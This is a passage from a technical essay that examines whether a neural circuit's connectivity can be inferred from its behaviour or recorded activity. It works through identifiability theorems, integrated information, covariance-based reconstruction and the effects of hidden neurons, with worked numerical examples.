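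How closely the two networks match depends on the delay. When He and colleagues compared them after one update, using the corresponding unit of the chain, the probability of an outcome differed by up to 0.477. After three updates, the largest difference was 0.074. An observer who can vary the delay could therefore tell this pair apart without inspecting the inside of either network.

A more general construction works for any recurrent network of this kind and any delay. It reproduces n units over T updates by arranging T + 1 copies of them in layers. Each unit after the first layer takes input from the layer before it, using the same rule as its original in the recurrent network. The last layer then has the same distribution of states as the recurrent network after T updates, but influence only runs forward. The layered network has n(T + 1) units, so reproducing 1,000 neurons over 1,000 updates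 takes about a million units. An observer who knew the size of the circuit could reject a network that large, but could not use size to distinguish the parity network from the chain, since both have four units.

He and colleagues measure the difference between the two mechanisms with integrated information, written φ. Roughly, φ is how much less a system constrains its own past and next states when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. In the chain, unit 1 has no incoming connections, so cutting off its input does no damage and φ is zero. In the parity network, every cut does some damage, and φ is 0.28 bits. Integrated information theory identifies φ with consciousness, which is contested, but the example requires only a quantity that depends on internal organisation and differs between two systems with the same behaviour.

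For behaviour at a single chosen delay, then, premise 2 has an exact proof.

### Why more trials do not help

He et al. use a quantity called the information distance, D*, to show that even a very long experiment would not reveal the slightest difference between the parity network and the chain. D* applies to a claim about a mechanism, such as "φ is greater than zero", and to an experiment with a given set of actions. Each action specifies what the researcher sets and what they record.

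Let θ be the true mechanism and θ′ a rival for which the claim is false. For each action a, let P(θ, a) be the distribution of results under θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average amount by which one result favours the true mechanism over the rival, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If the researcher spends a fraction w(a) of the trials on action a, then

D*(θ) = max over w of [ inf over θ′ of Σₐ w(a) KL( P(θ, a) ‖ P(θ′, a) ) ]

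For a given division of trials, the inner part gives the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to distinguish from the truth (inf, the infimum, is the smallest value or the limit that the values approach). The outer part maximises this evidence over the possible divisions of trials. D* is the resulting evidence per trial.

He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for deciding, as results arrive, whether and when to declare the claim true. Under any mechanism that makes the claim false, the probability of ever declaring it true must be at most a small number α. Suppose the chain and the parity network give the same distribution of results. Because the rule uses only the results, the probability of declaring "φ is greater than zero" is the same for both. This probability is at most α for the chain, where the claim is false, so it is also at most α for the parity network,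 where the claim is true, however many trials are run.

D* can also be zero when no rival matches exactly, as long as some rivals come arbitrarily close. If the probabilities of a rival's results differ from the true ones by at most ε per trial, then over n trials they differ by at most nε. For any n, some rival has an ε small enough to make this difference negligible.

When D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, that is about 300 trials. With this formula, researchers can distinguish a question that only needs many trials from one that an experiment cannot answer.

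### One recording inside the circuit

Recording one unit inside the circuit is enough to distinguish the parity network from the chain. If unit 2 is recorded one update after the input, the odds favouring the right network average 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that misreads 10 per cent of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. Unit 2 distinguishes the networks because it copies only unit 1 in the chain but also takes input from units 3 and 4 in the parity network, where its response to unit 1 is reversed if exactly one of those two is on.

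These odds compare only two candidate networks. A researcher who had not already narrowed the possibilities to this pair would need to rule out every other network in which unit 2 behaves the same way.

Recording most of a network's units can still leave φ very uncertain. He and colleagues considered a researcher who sets all four units of a parity network, lets it update once and records three of the units. The fourth unit's reliability affects only that unit's next state, which is not recorded, so it does not affect the data. Depending on that reliability, φ can be anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits. Any valid 95 per cent confidence interval for φ must therefore be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, and the largest possible φ for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits.

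That is close to a worst case, because it requires the three recorded units to be equally reliable, and φ reaches 1.13 bits only if the hidden unit has exactly the same reliability. If the recorded units have reliabilities of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, and we leave out exact ties, the minimum width falls to about 0.3 bits. Reading the units one update later also helps, because by then the hidden unit has influenced the recorded ones.

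Recording at longer delays does not always distinguish between possible networks. In a parity network with two hidden units and a known starting state, the recorded activity depends on the hidden units only through the product of their average multipliers. A network with multipliers of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore produces the same recordings at every delay as one with multipliers of 0.50 and 0.64, since both products are 0.32. Setting one hidden unit from outside, just once, is enough to tell the two networks apart.

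Even complete access does not guarantee a stable answer, because φ can jump. The cut is chosen by the damage per severed connection, but φ is the total damage from that cut, so its value changes abruptly when a different cut is chosen. In a parity network whose four units are equally reliable, φ is 1.13 bits, and the slightest decrease in one unit's reliability reduces it to 0.33 bits. This violates Hadamard's stability condition. He and colleagues show that near one such jump, D* shrinks with the square of the distance to it, so a network half as far from the jump needs about four times as many trials. They also fitted model networks to simulated data. Among the fits that predicted the next state almost perfectly, about 1 per cent gave a φ that was wrong by more than 20 per cent. The instability comes from φ, since the reliabilities themselves do not jump and a researcher with full access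 can estimate them as accurately as needed with enough trials.

### Trained networks with the same accuracy

The parity network and the chain are artificial, and He and colleagues chose their reliabilities to make them match. This raises the question of whether such differences also arise when nobody designs them.

To find out, the team trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a string of zeros and ones had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then looked for the units that carried the running answer. They fed a network one string, replaced the activity of some hidden units with the activity another string had produced, and let the network continue. If it then gave the answer for the other string, the replaced units had carried the information. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of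 units for which this worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

So networks with the same perfect score on the same task had different circuits. But accuracy measures only whether each network prefers the right answer, not how strongly, so these networks may not compute exactly the same function. The size of a circuit also depends on the 90 per cent threshold, and He and colleagues found that it could change during training while accuracy stayed the same. A two-unit circuit and a three-unit circuit may therefore be more alike than they appear.

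The same paper gives a more hopeful result for researchers who can intervene. He and colleagues tested claims of the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry this answer" in seven language models. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. They certified 220 of 223 claims, each with an error probability of at most 5 per cent, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. Models that performed equally well sometimes needed different numbers of heads. For recalling national capitals, one model needed exactly two heads and two others from the same family needed exactly three, although all three were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

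The 223 cases were selected, so the figure of 220 out of 223 doesn't mean that researchers could answer 99 per cent of all questions about mechanism. Before each audit, the team searched for promising sets of heads and tried them in a pilot. They registered claims that the pilot supported, and ran the audits that they predicted would fit within their resources. They could also overwrite any head in the model as often as they liked, which no experimenter can do with neurons in a brain.

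### When function determines form

The most serious objection to premise 2 comes from a group of theorems in which behaviour alone, with no access to the inside, determines every connection. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved such a theorem for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between input and output. With three hidden neurons and one input u, the output of such a network is

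y = c₀ + c₁ tanh(b₁u + d₁) + c₂ tanh(b₂u + d₂) + c₃ tanh(b₃u + d₃)

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, the b's are the weights into the hidden neurons, the c's are the weights out of them, and the d's shift each neuron's response. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. By Sussmann's theorem, if two minimal networks of this type give the same output for every input, their weights are the same apart from two kinds of change.

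Renumbering the hidden neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. So does reversing the signs of a neuron's b, c and d, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Three neurons have 3! = 6 orders and 2³ = 8 combinations of signs, which makes 48 equivalent settings of the weights. Renumbering doesn't alter the circuit, but the sign changes do, because they swap excitation and inhibition in a neuron's inputs and outputs. The 48 settings therefore describe 8 different organisations, whereas premise 2 might lead us to expect infinitely many.

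Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), proved the same for recurrent networks. One of their models is

dx/dt = −x + σ(Ax + Bu),  y = Cx

which is a close relative of the rate model. The matrix A holds the connections between neurons, B the connections from the inputs, and C the effect of each neuron on the outputs, while σ is the curve that converts a neuron's total input into its response. The observer never sees x. There may be far fewer inputs and outputs than neurons, so most of the circuit can be out of reach. Albertini and Sontag nevertheless showed that if two such networks respond identically to every input signal, they must have the same number of neurons and the same weights, up to renumbering and sign reversals. If σ lacks the symmetry of tanh, only renumbering remains.

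The theorem has four main conditions. Both networks follow the same equation with the same σ, though Albertini and Sontag also show that behaviour essentially determines σ if it is unknown. Every neuron is at rest when the experiment begins. The networks' outputs agree for all possible input signals. The weights are "generic", which excludes special values that satisfy certain polynomial equations and that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of taking. Albertini and Sontag's *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* gives a matching result for networks that update in steps.

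A single neuron shows how behaviour can reveal so much. Suppose its output is c·tanh(bu). For small inputs this is close to

cb·u − (cb³/3)·u³

The linear part of the response gives the product cb, and the curvature gives cb³. If cb = 2 and cb³ = 8, then b² = 4, so the weights must be b = 2 and c = 1, or the same pair with both signs reversed. If a neuron's response is a straight line, it has no curvature and determines only the product, so b = 1 with c = 2 fits as well as b = 2 with c = 1.

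Whole networks follow the same pattern. Albertini and Sontag note that if σ is a straight line, any invertible change of variables turns a network into another with the same behaviour, so infinitely many networks behave identically. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, study a simple linear case in which each neuron has four numbers: one for its input, one for its output and two for its connections to other neurons. A network of 1,000 neurons has 4,000 such numbers, but its behaviour depends on only four averages computed from them.

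Ger and Barak built two networks that agreed on those four averages but differed in others. Their outputs were identical, even with noise added to the inputs. When the researchers trained both networks on the same task, the outputs diverged, and only one network's progress stalled for a while. This happened because the course of learning depends on six further quantities that have no effect on current behaviour. Watching an animal learn might therefore reveal more about its circuits than watching it perform a task it has mastered. But to interpret the difference, a researcher would have to know how the synapses change during learning, which Ger and Barak knew because they had chosen the learning rule.

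The uniqueness theorems do not conflict with He and colleagues' feed-forward twins, because a twin matches a recurrent network at one chosen delay, whereas Albertini and Sontag require agreement at all times. For the networks their theorem covers, premise 2 is false even when behaviour is the only evidence, so it is not universally true.

### What the theorems require of a brain

The theorems assume exact knowledge of the whole function. An experimenter cannot try every input signal, and Moore's counting box shows why responses to a finite sample cannot determine the responses to all other inputs unless something limits the alternatives. An experimenter also cannot return a living brain to complete rest before each trial.

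Measurement error makes this worse. At an input of 1, a neuron with b = 2 and c = 1 and one with b = 1 and c = 2 have clearly different outputs, 0.96 and 1.52. At an input of 0.05, their outputs are 0.0997 and 0.0999, a difference of about a quarter of one per cent. An observer limited to weak inputs would need very precise measurements to detect the curvature that the theorem relies on.

Schierwagen wrote "in principle", so practical difficulties like these don't make his claim correct. With unlimited data, noise averages out, and the weights are identifiable in the usual sense. But some claims can't be certified with any finite number of noisy trials. Suppose the true network has three hidden neurons and a researcher wants to certify that it has no more than three. A fourth neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.001 would change the output by at most 0.001, because tanh never exceeds 1, and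 the weight could be smaller still. Some four-neuron networks therefore produce outputs arbitrarily close to those of the true network, and D* for this claim is zero.

Neurons that barely affect the output can still be a substantial part of the circuit. For example, two extra neurons with identical inputs and outgoing weights of 5 and −4.999 would together change the output by at most 0.001, because their effects nearly cancel. An anatomist would find two strongly connected neurons that are barely detectable from behaviour.

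The requirement of a known architecture is harder to meet, and better data would not help. Albertini and Sontag compare only networks in which every neuron follows the same equation and has the same response curve. Real neurons differ in their ion channels and communicate in spikes, and nobody has a complete list of the equations they might follow. The theorem therefore does not rule out a different type of circuit with the same behaviour. Very different architectures can behave almost identically. Given enough neurons, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as we like, including a function computed by a much deeper network. A researcher who assumed one hidden layer could fit the deeper network's behaviour to within any measurement error and still get its organisation wrong.

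Minimality is an equally problematic condition, because evolution need not produce the smallest circuit that does the job. If a hidden neuron has an outgoing weight of 2, two neurons with the same inputs can replace it without changing behaviour, provided their outgoing weights add up to 2. If such redundancy is allowed, infinitely many organisations again fit the behaviour. Behaviour would then determine at most the smallest network of the assumed type that could produce it, and the animal may have a different one.

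For deeper feed-forward networks, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* proves uniqueness under conditions that include every weight being nonzero. Networks with randomly chosen weights almost always meet this condition, but it requires every neuron in one layer to connect to every neuron in the next. In a brain, most pairs of neurons have no direct connection, and which pairs do is a large part of what an anatomist wants to know. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, extend the theory to networks with missing connections, but only for a specially constructed family of response curves. They still assume that the observer knows the curve and has the complete, noise-free function.

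## Inferring connections when every neuron is recorded

An observer who records every neuron sees the inputs to each neuron as well as its response. Microscopes can now follow activity across the whole brain of a nematode worm or a larval zebrafish. Such recordings inspired Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022) to ask, in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, which connections a circuit must have to produce the observed activity.

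A complete recording splits the inverse problem into smaller ones. In the rate model, the activity of neuron i depends directly only on row i of the connectivity matrix, so inferring the connections of a 1,000-neuron circuit becomes 1,000 separate problems with 1,000 unknown weights each. Feedback loops do not complicate these problems, because the recording already includes their effect on each neuron's inputs. As in the three-neuron circuit, each problem has a unique answer only if the inputs vary in enough different ways.

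### A neuron with three inputs

Suppose a neuron adds up three inputs with unknown weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. It responds with 1 to the pattern (1, 0, 1), in which neurons 1 and 3 are active, and also with 1 to the pattern (0, 1, 1). The recording gives two equations, w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 1. For any number t, both are satisfied by

(w₁, w₂, w₃) = (1 − t, 1 − t, t)

If t = 0, neuron 3 has no connection to the responding neuron. If t = 1, neuron 3 is its only source of input. If t = −1, neuron 3 inhibits it, and the other two neurons each excite it with strength 2. Even after recording every neuron without error, the observer cannot tell whether neuron 3 excites the responding neuron, inhibits it or has no connection to it.

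A third pattern, (0, 0, 1), tests neuron 3 alone. Suppose the receiving neuron is silent. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and Biswas and Fitzgerald study threshold-linear neurons, whose firing rate equals their total input when that is positive and is zero otherwise. For such a neuron, silence shows only that t is zero or less, so neuron 3 may have no connection to it or may inhibit it with any strength. If its response were linear for all inputs, silence would mean that t = 0, and the weights would be (1, 1, 0).

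The observer can infer more about neurons 1 and 2 from the same silence. Their weights are both 1 − t, which is at least 1 if t is zero or less. So the observer can be sure that both neurons excite the responding neuron, even without knowing whether neuron 3 connects to it.

Biswas and Fitzgerald generalise this example. For each pattern p they define

ηₚ = Σⱼ xₚⱼ wⱼ

where xₚⱼ is the activity of input neuron j in that pattern, so ηₚ is the total input that the pattern delivers. If the neuron responds, ηₚ must equal the response, and they call this direction in the space of weights constrained. If the neuron is silent, ηₚ can be zero or any negative number, and the direction is semiconstrained. Directions that no pattern tests are unconstrained. In the example, w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₃ are constrained, while w₃ is unconstrained before the third pattern and semiconstrained after it.

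In a larger example, a neuron with 1,000 possible inputs responds to 20 of 50 independent patterns. The space of possible weights then has 20 constrained directions, 30 semiconstrained ones and 950 unconstrained ones. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the responses, and most of them are very different from each other.

### Connections that every solution shares

Biswas and Fitzgerald call a connection certain if it is present and has the same sign in every set of weights that fits the data. Finding such connections often requires a limit on how strong the weights can be. Let W be the upper limit on the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

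Before the third pattern, the sum of squares in the example is 2(1 − t)² + t². If W is less than about 1.41, t must be positive, so neuron 3 must excite the responding neuron. If W is less than 1, t lies between 1/3 and 1, so all three neurons must excite it. A limit on total strength can therefore determine the sign of a connection without determining its exact strength.

Biswas and Fitzgerald derived an exact rule for patterns that each have length 1 and do not overlap (the sum of the products of their entries is zero). Let y be the length of the list of the neuron's responses. The connection from a given input neuron is certain if and only if

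y > W √[(s² + u²) / (e² + s² + u²)]

The quantity e measures how well the input neuron's activity matches the responses, and its sign is the sign of the connection. The quantity u is large if the input neuron was only weakly active across the patterns, so that the recording provides little evidence about its effect. The quantity s comes from patterns in which, judging by e, the input neuron's activity should have produced a response but the responding neuron was silent.

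In an example with two inputs, a single pattern of (0.6, 0.8) produces a response of 0.7, and W = 1. For neuron 1, e is 0.6, u is 0.8 and s is zero, so its connection is certain only if the response exceeds 0.8. For neuron 2 the threshold is 0.6, which the response exceeds, so only neuron 2's connection is certain. Neuron 1 alone would need a weight of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, which is over the limit, but neuron 2 alone could produce the response with a weight of 0.875.

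The two researchers tested the rule on simulated networks. In circuits with 4 to 100 input neurons, the number of connections the rule identified as certain grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, and every predicted sign matched the fitted network. They also fitted about 4,500 recurrent networks to one set of activity, and none violated the rule. A simpler version that treated the neurons' responses as linear sometimes predicted the wrong sign. Noise reduces the number of certain connections, partly because a neuron that seems to respond weakly may be silent, which turns an equation into an inequality.

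The exact rule applies only in a narrow set of cases. Activity patterns in real brains often overlap heavily, and for those Biswas and Fitzgerald offer only a conservative bound. The rule also assumes steady responses and a plausible value for W. Where it applies, though, infinitely many solutions can all contain the same excitatory connection, a possibility that Schierwagen overlooks.

### Activity that repeats itself

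An observer could remove the unconstrained directions by recording more patterns, but a circuit doing a simple task may not produce more. In *Probing the structure–function relationship with neural networks*, Mininni and Zanutto (2021) built networks of 1,024 on/off neurons that remember the order of recent stimuli. Each stimulus is one of two kinds, so remembering the last three requires eight network states. They first chose the firing states and the total input to each neuron, then solved linear equations for the weights.

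Eight states give only nine independent equations for each neuron's more than 1,000 incoming weights. The method picks the smallest weights that fit. An observer who watched the finished network perform the task perfectly and measured every neuron's total input would have the same nine equations, however many times the network repeated the task.

A network that repeats one pattern of spikes forever is a more extreme case. *Designing Complex Networks* (Memmesheimer and Timme, 2006) describes every network that can produce a given repeating pattern. Its model neurons fire at regular intervals when they receive no input, and each incoming spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. The paper assumes that the neurons' properties and the delays between them are known, so only the connection strengths have to be found.

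Suppose a neuron's voltage rises by 1 per unit of time, and the neuron fires and resets to zero when the voltage reaches 1. After it fires at time 0, two spikes arrive, one at time 0.3 with strength a and one at 0.6 with strength b, and the neuron next fires at 1.2. The voltage rises by 1.2 on its own in that time, so the two spikes must lower it by 0.2 in total, which means a + b = −0.2. Also, a must be less than 0.4, or the neuron would fire too early. The strengths a and b could be 0.3 and −0.5, or −0.5 and 0.3, or −0.2 and 0. All three pairs produce the same recorded spikes, even though the first two disagree about which input is excitatory and which is inhibitory.

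Each spike a neuron fires generally gives one equation for the strengths of its incoming connections, while its silent periods give only inequalities. If each of N neurons fires once per repetition, there are N equations for N² strengths, counting connections from neurons to themselves. Memmesheimer and Timme proved that, under mild conditions, this leaves a family of solutions with N(N − 1) dimensions. For 1,000 neurons, the family has 999,000 dimensions out of a possible million.

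They then built four networks of 1,000 neurons that all produce the same pattern. Two had connections spread fairly evenly among the neurons, while the other two had a few neurons with very many connections. One network of each type was purely inhibitory, and the other mixed excitation with inhibition. Simulations of all four matched the chosen pattern. This is a much better example for Schierwagen's argument than two circuits with the same behaviour, because the activity of every neuron is the same.

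The existence condition can fail too. Suppose the neuron in the example receives exactly one spike between firings, always from the same neighbour. If one gap between its firings is 1.2 and the next is 1.5, the neighbour's connection would need a strength of −0.2 in the first gap and −0.5 in the second. No network of these neurons with fixed connection strengths can produce that pattern.

Regularisation that favours low total connection strength gives a single answer, which depends on how the total is calculated. For networks of 16 neurons, Memmesheimer and Timme found that minimising the sum of squared strengths connected almost every neuron to every other. When they instead minimised the sum of the strengths, ignoring signs, most of the connections disappeared.

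In *Two Brains*, a Max Planck Society press release about this work, Memmesheimer said that any given dynamics "can normally be created by a variety of different networks". This is right if "dynamics" means one repeating pattern, but networks that share a pattern can still behave differently in other ways. Memmesheimer and Timme also compared two six-neuron networks that produce the same pattern. After a small disturbance, one returned to the pattern and the other drifted to a different one.

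### A case with enough equations

The same kind of calculation can give a unique answer if the neurons fire in enough different circumstances. *Estimating neural connection strengths from firing intervals* (Kristoffersen, Nielsen and Solem, 2024) studies a network in which each neuron is either firing or not. Each neuron's effect on the others builds up while it fires and fades afterwards. A neuron fires whenever the weighted sum of these effects, plus its outside input, is zero or more.

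The problem looks hard because a small change in one weight can alter when every neuron fires. But once the observer has recorded when each neuron fires, they can calculate how strong its effect on others was at every moment, without knowing any weights. At the instant when neuron i starts to fire, its total input crosses zero, so

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sⱼ = −Bᵢ

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron j, sⱼ is the strength of neuron j's effect (allowing for the delay) and Bᵢ is the outside input. Everything except the weights is known, so each start of firing gives one linear equation.

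For instance, suppose a neuron has two inputs. It starts firing at one moment when their effects are 0.5 and 0.4 and the outside input is −0.9, and at another when their effects are 0.2 and 0.6 and the outside input is −0.8. The equations are 0.5w₁ + 0.4w₂ = 0.9 and 0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.8, and the only solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1.

In a network of n neurons, this method can determine a neuron's weights uniquely only if the neuron starts firing at least n times, under conditions that give independent equations. A neuron that never fires gives only inequalities. Kristoffersen and colleagues also showed that the problem becomes ill-conditioned if a neuron's firings come close together or if many neurons fire nearly in synchrony.

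The observer must know the network's outside inputs, delay and initial state, and Kristoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that real imaging experiments do not provide all of these. But the example still counts against Schierwagen on what is impossible in principle, because the observer can identify every weight from enough varied activity, even though the network is strongly nonlinear and the recording shows only when its neurons fire.

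### Covariance at a single moment

Noise can help an observer because it pushes a circuit through combinations of activity that a repeating pattern never reaches. Whether this is enough to infer the connections depends on what the observer calculates from the recording. Many studies start with the covariances between pairs of neurons.

Take the rate model with a straight line for φ, and let the outside input be random noise that is equally strong for every neuron and independent between neurons. If I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and A = I − J, the model becomes

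dx/dt = −Ax + noise

Let C be the matrix of covariances between neurons at the same moment, and choose the strength of the noise so that an unconnected neuron has a variance of 1. Over a short time dt, the decay and the connections change C by −(AC + CAᵀ)dt, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The noise adds 2I dt. It affects only the diagonal because the noise in different neurons is independent. Once the circuit has settled, the two changes cancel:

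AC + CAᵀ = 2I

This equation links the connections to the covariances. Because C is symmetric, CAᵀ is just AC with its rows and columns swapped. The equation therefore says nothing about any part of AC that changes sign when rows and columns swap, because that part cancels out. So AC = I + S, where S is any matrix with Sᵢⱼ = −Sⱼᵢ, and

J = I − (I + S)C⁻¹

Every choice of S gives a stable network with exactly the same covariances. The diagonal of S is zero and its lower half mirrors its upper half, so it contains n(n − 1)/2 free numbers. For 1,000 neurons, 499,500 of the million parameters in the connectivity matrix stay free, even with unlimited data.

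Two neurons are enough to see this. Let neuron 1 excite neuron 2 with strength k, and let neuron 2 inhibit neuron 1 with strength −k. Then

A = [1, k; −k, 1]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Adding A to Aᵀ gives 2I whatever the value of k, so C = I solves the equation. Each neuron has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is zero. Two unconnected neurons give the same result. An observer who relied on these covariances could miss a very strong loop altogether.

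If an anatomist has ruled out connections from neurons to themselves, the covariances of two neurons normally identify the remaining connections. This loop is an exception. In larger circuits, ruling out self-connections helps much less and usually leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 numbers undetermined, which is 498,501 for 1,000 neurons.

### Assuming that connections are sparse

Two neurons can be correlated because a third drives both, so a correlation alone does not show a direct connection. Because most pairs of neurons in a brain have no direct connection, an observer might look for the network with the fewest connections that fits the correlations. *Reconstructing networks from spike train data* (Bernstein Center Freiburg, 2013) describes how Volker Pernice and Stefan Rotter used this idea. They found that, under certain conditions, this method could recover the network and, to their surprise,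 the direction of its connections.

The linear network shows how this can work. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with strength 1 and there are no other connections. The equation then gives variances of 1 and 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5. If s is the free number in S, the networks that fit these values have the following connections:

| Connection | Strength |
|---|---|
| Neuron 1 to itself | 0.4s − 0.2 |
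| Neuron 2 to itself | 0.2 − 0.4s |
| Neuron 1 to neuron 2 | 0.4 + 1.2s |
| Neuron 2 to neuron 1 | 0.4 − 0.8s |

If s = 0.5, three of the four connections vanish, leaving the true circuit. No other value of s removes more than one, so the true circuit is the sparsest. Neuron 2 varies more than neuron 1 because it receives neuron 1's activity on top of its own noise, and this difference is a clue to the connection's direction.

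That clue depends on the noise being equally strong in both neurons. If neuron 2 might be noisier, a single connection of strength 2/3 from neuron 2 to neuron 1 could give the same covariances. Assuming sparsity also gives the wrong answer for the loop of k and −k, because the sparsest network that fits the covariances has no connections.

Sparse wiring can make reconstruction easier even when researchers use more of the recording than these covariances. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) compared simulated spiking networks in which each possible connection existed with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2. Reconstruction was substantially more accurate for the sparser network. Part of this improvement arose because even guessing produces fewer errors when there are fewer connections, but the sparser network was still reconstructed more accurately after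 accounting for that.

### Using the order of events

The covariances at a single moment discard the order in which things happen. Let K(τ) be the matrix of lagged covariances, which compares each neuron's activity with every neuron's activity a time τ earlier. For the linear network,

K(τ) = e^(−Aτ) C

In the two-neuron loop, the covariance between neuron 2's activity and neuron 1's activity a time τ earlier is e^(−τ) sin(kτ), and the covariance in the other direction has the same size but the opposite sign. If k = 1, the two values at a lag of 0.5 are about 0.29 and −0.29, whereas both are zero for unconnected neurons. As the lag shrinks to zero, the slope of the first covariance approaches k, so the lagged covariances determine the strength of the loop.

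The same method works for any number of neurons. The slope of K at zero lag is −AC, so

J = I + K′(0) C⁻¹

where K′(0) is that slope, measured for positive lags. The free matrix S has gone, and every entry of the connectivity matrix is identifiable. The calculation does not even need the noise to be equal or independent between neurons. It needs the noise at each moment to be unrelated to the noise before it, and no neuron's activity can be an exact weighted sum of the others'.

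Recording every neuron is not enough to infer the connections if the samples are too far apart. Suppose the observer samples the loop every 0.5 units of time. A loop with k = 1 and one with k = 1 + 4π (about 13.6) then have the same covariances at every sampled lag, because the stronger loop goes through exactly one extra cycle between samples. If the noise is Gaussian, no other statistic calculated from the samples can distinguish them either, however long the recording lasts.

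*Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* extends the use of lagged covariances to spiking neurons whose response curves and synapses the observer does not know in detail. Its uniqueness proof relies on effects coming after their causes. Suppose two networks have the same covariances at every lag. The proof constructs a matrix that converts one network's response to noise into the other's. Because both networks are stable and respond only to the past, this matrix can depend only on the past. Because the covariances match, its inverse is the same matrix with time reversed, which depends only on the future. Both can be true only if the matrix acts without delay. Since signals take time to cross a synapse, such a matrix cannot alter the connections between neurons, so the two networks must have the same effective connections.

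The paper also gives a practical way to estimate these connections. A direct connection produces a fast peak in the lagged covariance between two neurons, while routes through other neurons produce slower peaks, so direct connections dominate at high frequencies. The method needs a lot of data, and the paper's simulated test used 5.6 hours of spikes.

An effective connection in this theory is the synapse's strength and time course multiplied by the gain of the receiving neuron, meaning how strongly its firing responds to a small input. A synapse of strength 2 onto a neuron with gain 1 has the same effective connection as a synapse of strength 1 onto a neuron with gain 2 if their time courses match, so the covariances cannot distinguish them. But if the receiving neuron responds to its input at all, an effective connection of zero means there is no synapse. Recording every neuron therefore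 reveals which neurons connect to which, at least for the networks the theorem covers.

### Which versions of premise 2 hold

Premise 2, that different organisations give the same activity, is true for complete recordings of some circuits, as Memmesheimer and Timme's four networks show. It is also true if "activity" means only the covariances at a single moment, or samples taken too slowly. Schierwagen's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that some other organisation always matches the activity of every neuron, however varied the activity and however finely the observer records it. The theorem on spiking networks contradicts that claim, and the linear network with noise is a simpler counterexample.

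Like the theorems about behaviour, these results assume an equation, or at least a class of equations, for the neurons. The observer can test that assumption with further patterns. In the three-input example, the two responses and the silence imply that neurons 1 and 2 have weights of at least 1, so the pattern (1, 1, 0) must produce a response of at least 2. A response of 1.4 would rule out a threshold-linear neuron adding these three inputs. If the response fits, an anatomist can still check whether the connections from neurons 1 and 2 exist.

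## Inferring connections when some neurons are hidden

Researchers can record almost every neuron in a worm, but not in a mammal. Even the largest recordings, of tens of thousands of neurons, capture a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits, as Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*.

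When some neurons are hidden, part of the input to each recorded neuron is missing from the data, and recording the same neurons for longer does not supply it. By contrast, when a complete recording fits several circuits, the usual reason is that the activity has not varied enough, and more varied activity can show which circuit is correct.

### Effective connections

Take the rate model with a straight line for φ and wait until the activity settles. Let W be the connectivity matrix, and sort the neurons into recorded ones (r) and hidden ones (h). Each neuron's activity then equals its weighted input from the others plus its outside input u:

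x_r = W_rr x_r + W_rh x_h + u_r

x_h = W_hr x_r + W_hh x_h + u_h

The block W_rr holds the connections among recorded neurons and W_hh those among hidden neurons. W_hr holds the connections from recorded to hidden neurons, and W_rh those from hidden to recorded neurons. Solving the second equation for the hidden activity gives

x_h = (I − W_hh)⁻¹ (W_hr x_r + u_h)

Putting this into the first equation removes x_h and leaves

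x_r = W_eff x_r + u_r + W_rh (I − W_hh)⁻¹ u_h

where

W_eff = W_rr + W_rh (I − W_hh)⁻¹ W_hr

W_eff is the matrix of effective connections. Its first term contains the real connections between recorded neurons. The second adds up every route that leaves a recorded neuron, passes through hidden ones and arrives at a recorded neuron. If the hidden connections are not too strong, (I − W_hh)⁻¹ equals I + W_hh + W_hh² + …, where successive terms correspond to routes through one, two, three or more hidden neurons.

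Suppose neuron A excites a hidden neuron with strength 0.8, and the hidden neuron excites neuron B with strength 0.5. The effective connection from A to B is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as a direct connection of 0.4. If A excites the hidden neuron with strength only 0.4, the effective connection is still 0.4 when the hidden neuron also excites itself with strength 0.5, because the self-excitation doubles its response: 0.5 × 1/(1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.4. And if A has a direct connection of 0.4 to B and a hidden inhibitory path with strength −0.4, the two neurons look unconnected.

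An observer who knows the inputs to the recorded neurons and sees enough different steady states can work out W_eff, but cannot determine its two terms separately, however many steady states they see.

### Different circuits with identical recordings

Timing provides another clue, since a signal that passes through a hidden neuron usually takes longer to arrive, but the observer has to know how long a direct connection would take. For example, in a linear network that runs in time steps, with independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise in every neuron, A might act on a hidden neuron after one step, and the hidden neuron on B one step later. B then receives, say, 0.4 times A's activity from two steps earlier, plus some of the hidden neuron's noise. A direct connection with a strength of 0.4 and a two-step delay, onto a slightly noisier B, would produce exactly the same statistics at every delay.

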